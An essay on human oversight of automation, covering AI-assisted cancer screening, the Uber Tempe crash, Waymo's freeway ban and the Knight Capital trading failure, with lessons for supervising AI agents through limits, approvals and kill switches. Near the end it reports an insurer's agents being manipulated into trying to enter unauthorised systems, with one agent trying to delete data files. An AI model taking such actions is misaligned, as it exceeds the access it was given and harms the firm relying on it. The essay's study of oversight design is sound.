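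Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, instead protected the radiologists' judgment by having them read the scans without knowing the software's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the software scored a scan above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the software found about 4% more cancers than ordinary double reading by two radiologists. That is much less than MASAI's 29%, but the two trials used different software, so we can't tell from these results which arrangement is better. The difference does suggest that hiding the software's result may have a drawback as well as a benefit.

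### Colonoscopy before and after AI

MASAI tested radiologists while they had the software, so it does not show how well they would read scans without it after years of use. A study of colonoscopy comes closer to testing that. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. AI can raise this rate by marking possible growths on the screen.

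Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the software in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

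In a before-and-after comparison, the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime are counted as effects of the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors and healthier patients could each lower the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which may partly be regression to the mean, since unusually good months tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

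The examinations with AI give another reason to doubt that doctors lost skill. After the clinics introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% of those without it, compared with 28.4% before the introduction. For a loss of skill to explain the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%, it would have had to outweigh any help from the software. A change in patients could have lowered both later rates without any loss of skill, and the drop to 25.3% could also be chance. Clinics that didn't adopt the software that winter would have made a useful comparison, because the screening programme stopped for them too.

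Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect the doctors became less motivated and focused when the software was off. If so, the problem is closer to complacency than to the gradual skill loss that Bainbridge predicted, and might be easier to reverse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a decline lasts. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed. The table gives the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

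| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The experienced doctors may still have declined modestly, but probably not as much as the doctors in Poland, although the two studies counted different things. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once the software is gone, because the Norwegians had lost it altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still had it on other days. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the software, because it did not help them find more polyps.

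Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady. But the doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which would hide a loss of skill. The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy therefore comes from one study with a strong rival explanation, and the studies against it could have missed a small effect.

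### What other experiments found

MASAI's success is unusual for a decision task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations often underperformed in decision-making but showed more promise in creative work. They also tended to do better when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone.

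A person who reviews a good AI system's answers may make the results less accurate. Suppose that the system is right in 90 cases out of 100, and the reviewer corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly overrides six of its correct answers. Together they are right in 88 cases. To improve on the system, the reviewer has to correct more errors than they introduce, and a better system leaves fewer errors to correct.

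MASAI is consistent with the meta-analysis because it compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and no scans were read by AI alone. People using AI can do as well as or better than people without it and still do much worse than the AI alone. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Their median score was 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

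Sánchez suggests that the mammography and GPT-4 results may differ because one kind of output is harder to check than the other. A radiologist can check a circled spot by looking at it, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No study has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, people who supervise agents face the harder kind of checking, since a finished analysis or a reply to a client is more like the diagnosis than the circled spot.

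Later work is more encouraging about having people and AI each give an opinion. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors. A person in such a group contributes a diagnosis instead of approving the machine's. The method depends on people and machines making different errors, which they don't always do. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers approved nearly all the commands that the automated check had missed.

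### What an office with agents lacks

The Swedish researchers tested the whole arrangement on real patients and checked its safety in the first 80,000 women before enrolment ended. By contrast, Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before it had been independently evaluated. The eventual evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had not noticed the problem, because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

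An office that starts using an agent is usually in the same position as those hospitals. It has the vendor's figures and its staff's impressions, but no comparison with how the work went before. Many offices could run a small trial, sending a random half of routine cases to the agent and a reviewer and leaving the other half to staff alone. They would need to measure errors the same way in both halves.

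MASAI's division of work is easier to copy. The protocol specified in advance which scans got two readers, when the radiologist saw the software's marks, who decided difficult cases and what happened if the software failed. An office rule that "a person reviews the agent's work" specifies none of this. Radiologists also get advice from professional bodies. A joint statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns that automation bias can weaken oversight. Clerks who supervise agents seldom have professional bodies to advise them. They may not have a usable risk score either, so their employer would have to work out from past cases which kinds of case can safely get a single quick check.

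The outcome register is the hardest part to reproduce. Swedish cancer registries record a woman's cancer whether or not anyone suspects that a radiologist missed it. If an agent wrongly charges a tenant a late fee and the tenant pays it, no register records the mistake. The office can't calculate what share of the agent's errors its reviewers catch, so a reviewer who misses most errors may look as good as one who misses few. The nearest substitute is to have someone redo a random sample of approved cases without seeing the agent's answer.

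Records of known outcomes can also be used to test new versions of software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of a commercial program on old Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. Interval cancers showed no improvement, as both versions gave the top score to about 45% of them. An office that kept a few hundred old cases with verified answers could test each new version of its agent in the same way within days. By comparison, MASAI's final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and an office would have replaced its agent several times by then.

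Clinicians in these studies practised without AI as a by-product of the research. Randomisation in MASAI meant that radiologists read unaided for about half their sessions, and the Polish clinics had days with the software off. Once a programme uses AI for every scan, clinicians lose that practice and nobody can measure their unaided skill, unless someone schedules sessions without AI. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians do without AI, but says this idea needs testing too. Employers are hearing similar proposals for AI agents, including staff rotation.

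An office has a financial reason to skip unaided practice, since it bought the agent to avoid that work. Occasional practice may not be enough anyway. The Polish doctors were still doing almost half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell, so if the software caused the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

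## Safety drivers and driverless fleets

A radiologist has to decide something about every scan, with or without AI. A safety driver, the employee who sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car, may have nothing to do for most of an hour and then need to react within a few seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down.

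### Six seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car, a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software added, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting.

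| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
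| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been. Without that record, it predicted she would stay still or move along the next lane, so it never detected that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

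Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver got no alert when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. The board's figures imply that, with 1.2 seconds left, the car had to decelerate at about 0.85 g to stop in time, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. Uber had capped automatic braking at 0.71 g, but police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Brakes need a moment to reach full force, so braking at once might not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the speed of impact.

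An attentive driver would have had more time. The NTSB put it at two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, as she entered the lane beside it, and the NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her. When police repeated the approach at night, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody was there, so the test overstates what a driver would normally see, but nothing blocked the view.

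### Watching a machine that rarely fails

While the car was moving, Vasquez looked down towards the centre console 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. In 39 minutes on public roads, the software had handed control to her once, for about ten seconds. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

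The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of complacency. Other people given the same job behaved similarly. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022) recounts that in 2013 Google let employees commute in its self-driving cars and told them to watch the road, but they typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided that only full automation was acceptable. Uber's safety drivers in Pittsburgh told Wired they had found it easier to concentrate early on, when the cars made frequent and dramatic mistakes.

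Complacency only partly explains the crash, though, because playing a television show is a decision, unlike a lapse in attention. Long experience of a car that needs no help can make that decision feel harmless, and an employer can plan for this.

### What Uber had taken away

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat called out cyclists and stop signs, and a colleague with a laptop confirmed that the software had detected them. This gave both a reason to keep looking. About five months before the crash, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber denies that cost was a factor.

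Two drivers whom Uber fired for using their phones told Wired that they would not have done so with a colleague beside them. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives asking them to put the second person back in the cars and make the fleet much smaller.

Every car had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept no count of its checks, so nobody can tell whether those 18 were most of the offenders or a small fraction. NTSB investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez, who had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

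The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British laboratory's track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also ended in a miss or a much slower impact. Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash, and both systems were working together when it resumed testing nine months later.

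The NTSB attributed these decisions to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department and no formal safety plan, and its head of operations acted as safety manager without experience in the field. The division's policy was to test drivers for drugs before hiring them and after accidents, but it never tested Vasquez. Nothing suggests that drugs affected her driving, but a company that doesn't enforce one written rule may not enforce others, such as the ban on phones.

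When testing resumed, Uber again put two people in each car, kept the speed to 25 mph and limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The chime is a technical control, but the report helps only if the supervisor has time to read it and the authority to act.

In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company refused to apply for a permit. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona, which required very little and did not make companies submit a safety plan if they kept a person in the car.

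### One conviction

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg, who had methamphetamine in her blood, crossed outside a crosswalk.

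The criminal case was much narrower. The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen. The case then returned to the local office, which charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Streetsblog USA's *Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reported that street safety advocates criticized the charge for leaving out her employer and the car's designers.

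In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Fortune, 2019).

### Was the driver at fault?

Elish opens her article on the moral crumple zone with this crash. When she wrote it, it was still unclear whether Vasquez would face charges. A person in a moral crumple zone has little control over the failure, but Vasquez had a good deal. She could brake or steer at any moment, she had a clear view, and her training had covered pedestrians who step into the road. Nothing misled her about what was in front of the car, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island acted on a misleading gauge. She also knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel, and the prosecutor told the court that she had only one job.

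Her lawyers disputed part of this, saying the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work phone running a messaging program that Uber employees used. Reading an employer's messages would be a different kind of lapse from watching television. But soon after the crash she had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, and its data showed no activity at that point. She pleaded guilty, so no trial tested these accounts.

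Visual Expert objects that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the supervisor as the cause. It also cites evidence that people who supervise a self-driving car perform worse than people who are driving. That evidence weakens the estimate of two to four seconds, since someone who has not been steering may need longer to understand the situation and take over. But it doesn't excuse the supervisor for looking away from the road for a third of the trip.

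Vasquez was therefore at fault, and the crumple zone describes her case only in part. It better describes the decisions made above her. By late 2017, Uber's cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. If the drivers had looked away 1% of the time (an invented figure), the cars would have travelled about 840 miles a week with nobody watching. No individual driver could do much to reduce that total, but Uber could have put a second person back in each car, watched the recordings or left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Her lawyer told the judge that, with one employee per car, a crash was bound to happen eventually. The outcome was lopsided more because the people who had designed her job never faced serious criminal scrutiny than because Vasquez was convicted.

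### Cars with no one at the wheel

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers in cars with no driver, so nobody has to sit watching an empty road and get bored. When the software can't interpret a situation, such as a blocked lane, the car can contact remote staff. They look at its camera images and answer a question or suggest a path, while the software continues to drive. One person can support many cars this way, answering requests as they come in.

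Remote help fails when the software doesn't detect that it needs it. In Tempe, Uber's software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote helper would have received no request until it was too late. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one would likewise not request help.

California's rules, as the NTSB described them in 2019, require companies that test without a driver to monitor each vehicle's status remotely at all times. But a car's systems can all register as working while it drives into a construction site. Regulators, who look for patterns across a fleet, are partly responsible for noticing such failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and carrying the public, and companies with test permits must report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration,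 a federal agency, can act against safety defects in vehicles, usually through a recall.

Reporting requirements can distort how companies behave. California made companies report how often their software disengaged or a safety driver took over. Critics cited by the NTSB warned that a company could lower this number by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

### California's freeway restriction

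On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic, and a motorist's video of it spread on social media.

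Six days after the Route 101 incident, the DMV barred Waymo from all the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The order applies to Waymo's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026) and stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. This was its second freeway halt of 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

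The DMV was a different kind of overseer from Vasquez. It could not have stopped any of the three cars on Route 101, but it could recognise a recurring fault and remove every Waymo in the state from the roads where that fault was most dangerous, while the cars kept running on city streets. A human driver who misreads a row of cones makes one mistake, but thousands of cars running the same software may all misread the cones in the same way, and one order can deal with all of those cars.

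Waymo's overall record is good. By the company's own analysis, its cars are involved in about a fifth as many injury crashes as human drivers would be over the same distance. Even with a fairly large error in that comparison, Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes.

The two findings are compatible. A count of injury crashes leaves out a car that enters a closed lane and hurts nobody, even if workers are standing a few yards away. The average also provides little information about freeways, because city streets probably account for most of the total. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in only five of its operating areas.

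The safety record counts against a broader ban. If Waymo's cars really are involved in a fifth as many injury crashes, taking them off city streets would move passengers into cars that crash more often. Even the freeway restriction may have this effect, because some passengers will now make the same trip with a human driver. The DMV had reason to accept that risk, since Waymo's earlier corrections had not worked and the next incursion could kill a road worker.

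### What carries over to agents that run for hours

An employee who keeps an agent's log open in one window while working in another is in much the same position as Vasquez. The agent may run for six hours and need help once. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users of Claude Code tended to move towards this kind of supervision. The Tempe crash suggests that an employer should assume that employee will miss things and not make them the only safeguard.

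Employers can make similar mistakes to Uber's with agents in an office. A housing association might turn off its accounting software's warning about duplicate fees because it keeps interrupting the rent agent, much as Uber turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. An employer that records every approval but never looks at the records would repeat Uber's failure to make proper use of its cameras. The remedies also apply in offices. A second person can share the supervision of a long run, and a supervisor can review a random sample of sessions and record how many were reviewed. Better still, the agent can stop at set points and ask someone a specific question, which is closer to Waymo's remote assistance than to Uber's safety driver.

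As on the road, an agent can ask for help only with problems it detects. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group had no reason to ask anyone about that choice, because nothing in its run had failed. Somebody still has to check the work even when the agent hasn't asked for help.

AI agents that handle payments and emails differ from self-driving cars in danger and speed. A car at 44 mph covers about 65 feet every second and cannot wait for a person's approval, but most payments and emails can. Employers can therefore require approval before an agent's few irreversible actions, an option Uber did not have in traffic. Failures on the road are easier to see, however. Police officers and passing motorists notice a car in a closed lane, while the tenant who pays a wrong late fee may be the only person who sees the error.

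California could act within a week because it already had the authority. The state has required permits for testing automated vehicles since 2014, and Waymo could not carry passengers without one. A company that sells an agent for office work generally needs no permit. If the agent makes the same mistake at 500 customers, each may see only one odd case, and perhaps only the vendor can spot the pattern. Financial regulators have some comparable powers over automated trading, but in most offices no outside authority can order every copy of an agent to stop doing one kind of task.

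## Limits on automated trading after the Knight Capital failure

Automated trading systems can send over a thousand orders a second, so a person could not approve each one. US rules instead require brokers to set limits and have software check each order against them before it goes out. The rules hold chief executives responsible for these limits. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because of an error that working limits would have contained.

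### Forty-five minutes of orders

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in the order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). According to the SEC, Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

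Knight's order router, SMARS, still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step elsewhere in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

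When trading began on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

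Senior staff noticed a large position building up as the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router, SMARS, stayed connected to the market. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg too. Knight had people on the loop with the power to disconnect SMARS, but it had no procedure for when they should do so.

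### Why 97 emails did not help

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for early trading caused an internal system to email a group of employees. By 9:30, it had sent 97 messages that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They went to a group, with no sign that any one person had to respond. They referred to Power Peg, a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, as "disabled", which suggests it was switched off, when the danger was that it could still run. Only a reader who knew the history of the code could have seen a reason to keep the router out of the market that morning.

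The SEC concluded that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure. For that to work, someone would have needed the job of reading them and the authority to delay the router's start. A safer design would have kept a server offline until someone had dealt with the error, instead of letting orders through when nobody acted on the emails.

### The market access rule

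The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of failure. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers send orders under the broker's identity. Knight had to comply from July 2011, although the SEC postponed some requirements until November 2011.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 10,000 shares at $30. Before the $300,000 order leaves the broker, software must check whether it would take the customer over a preset credit limit or the broker over a firm-wide one. The software must also check for likely mistakes, such as three extra zeros on the quantity, a price far from the market's or a repeat of an order just sent. If the order fails a check, the broker's system must block it, because an alert after the trade would come too late.

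The broker must keep these controls under its own direct control, so customers cannot switch them off. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception for some controls that enforce other trading regulations. A broker may hand these to a customer that is also a broker, but only if the customer is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

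The broker must also document its controls and review at least once a year whether they work. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. This certification is based on periodic testing of the controls, according to *Market Access Rule* by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator.

Knight had failed at almost every step. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. Its compliance department had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it fixed only that problem.

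The chief executive's certificate for 2012 stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error. More seriously, the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all wrongly believed the firm was compliant, so correcting the wording would have made the certificate false. Green sees this danger in human oversight rules, because a signature makes a doubtful system look safe.

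Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) said was the first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so the firm had ample reason to set limits even without a fine. The rule matters more for other investors and firms, which an error can harm even though they have no say in how a broker sets up its software.

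### How a limit bounds the loss

Suppose a faulty program buys $1 million of shares a second in orders of $10,000 each, and the firm later sells them at a 5% loss. If *r* is the amount bought per second, *t* the seconds until someone stops the program, *L* the limit on the total position and *d* the share of its value lost on resale, then

loss = *d* × the smaller of *rt* and *L*.

The table compares having no limit with having a limit of $20 million.

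| Time until someone stops the program | Loss without a limit | Loss with a $20 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| 1 minute | $3 million | $1 million |
| 5 minutes | $15 million | $1 million |
| 45 minutes | $135 million | $1 million |

After 20 seconds, the loss no longer depends on how alert anyone is. A bigger fall in the share price would still increase the loss, because the limit caps only the size of the position.

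A limit on the size of each order would not have helped, since each $10,000 order looks ordinary on its own. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares. The software has to add up all the orders, including those sent but not yet filled. Knight's position limits did not count unfilled orders.

If Knight's positions grew at an even rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. Its losses were about 7% of its positions, so a $2 million position would have cost it about $140,000. Orders already sent to the exchanges would have added to that, but the total would still have been a tiny fraction of the $460 million Knight lost.

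### Kill switches and trading halts

Exchanges have their own safeguards in case a broker's limits fail. One is a kill switch, which cancels a firm's unfilled orders and blocks new ones. A person can trigger it, or it can trigger automatically when the firm reaches a preset exposure limit. European rules have required trading venues and firms that trade by algorithm to have this function since 2018, and several US exchanges offer it to their members.

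A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. If someone had stopped Knight's trading after five minutes, the firm would still have held about $740 million in unwanted positions, assuming they grew at a steady rate. An automatic trigger would have worked faster, provided Knight had chosen a sensible threshold.

Market-wide halts guard against sharp falls across the whole market. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless it is late in the day. At 20% they stop trading until the next day. These halts give people time to work out what is happening, and exchanges used them four times in March 2020 as the pandemic spread. They would not have stopped Knight, which was buying some stocks and selling others while the index hardly moved.

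### Who decides

Under these rules, people at the broker choose the limits, the chief executive vouches for them, and staff at the broker or exchange can shut the system down, but nobody approves individual orders. The most important decision comes before trading starts, when there is time to consider how much the firm can afford to lose. By contrast, a standing rule of "ask", which most rule-setters in Yan's simulation preferred, only postpones the decision.

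Setting the limit still takes judgment. If the firm in the example sometimes has good reason to buy $30 million of shares, a $20 million limit will block those purchases. Raising it to $50 million increases the possible loss from $1 million to $2.5 million. Staff who raise the limit whenever it blocks an order will end up with no protection, much like programmers who approve every prompt.

FINRA also requires staff who design or significantly change trading algorithms to register with it, so they answer to the regulator. Few offices that use AI agents could name the person responsible for the agents' limits, let alone show that this person is professionally registered.

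A simple automated limit would have helped Knight far more than another person watching the screen. The rule had required such a limit for months, but Knight didn't have one because its managers never checked whether the router could exceed it. The case doesn't show how well the rule works in general, because the orders that brokers' software blocks rarely make the news.

### What carries over to agents

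A share order names a stock, a quantity and usually a price, so software can calculate its value and add that to a running total. The order also has to pass through a broker to reach an exchange, so the broker can check it first.

An AI agent's actions have no common unit for setting limits. Under a limit of 100 emails an hour, a meeting reminder counts the same as a tenant's medical records sent to the wrong address. One bad email may do serious harm, whereas a single 100-share order could hardly have hurt Knight. The agent may also have several ways to do the same thing. If a company blocks deletions in its file manager, the agent might still delete a file from the command line.

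A company can route all of an agent's actions through one checkpoint. The automated check on Claude Code's commands does something similar, but it has to assess what a command would do and whether the user wanted it. A broker's software mostly compares numbers, which is much easier to test.

The method should work well for the parts of an agent's job that people can count. A housing association could cap the rent agent at 20 late fees and £500 per run, enforce the cap in the accounting system, and have someone investigate when the agent reaches it before letting the agent continue. If the agent misread the bank records and tried to charge all 400 tenants £25, the cap would limit the charges to £500 instead of £10,000. It would not stop a wrong fee for the one tenant whose sister had paid the rent, because a single fee is well below any useful limit.

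### What financial regulators say about agents

Financial regulators have started to address agents directly, mostly with advice. In December 2025, FINRA's *GenAI* warned that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict an agent's actions. FINRA also confirmed that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. An agent that trades through a broker should therefore be subject to the same pre-trade limits as any other program.

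In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 article on FINRA's talks with its members, senior FINRA executive Greg Ruppert wrote that firms were beginning to look at several types of AI agent, including "trade execution agents". He cautioned that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. By December 2026, FINRA was suggesting that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that it also recommended detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of FINRA's member firms had told it they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

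Knight's experience suggests adding a rule about when to use the authority to disconnect a system. Its staff could have disconnected SMARS at any time, but they spent the 45 minutes trying to repair it.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has given more attention to the limits of human review. Its June 2026 draft guidance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, offered a voluntary "menu" of practices and recommended matching oversight to a system's risk and autonomy. The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the draft warned that an agent might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. The draft proposed human approval for high-risk actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points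 banks towards AI monitoring AI* interpreted the draft as steering banks towards automated monitoring, because people cannot review everything that AI systems do at scale.

One respondent to the consultation, Stephen T, wanted firms to test whether they can deactivate an agent. He cited the draft's statement that overriding or repairing an agent's actions "can be difficult or impossible".

The final version, published in October, strengthened the advice on agents. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees", warning that agents do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026)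 describes one of the report's cases, in which a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Restricting the agent's access could have prevented that, but a spending limit would not have.

Approval triggers put a person back in the loop, but approval fatigue could undermine that review if the triggers produce more requests than the person can consider properly.

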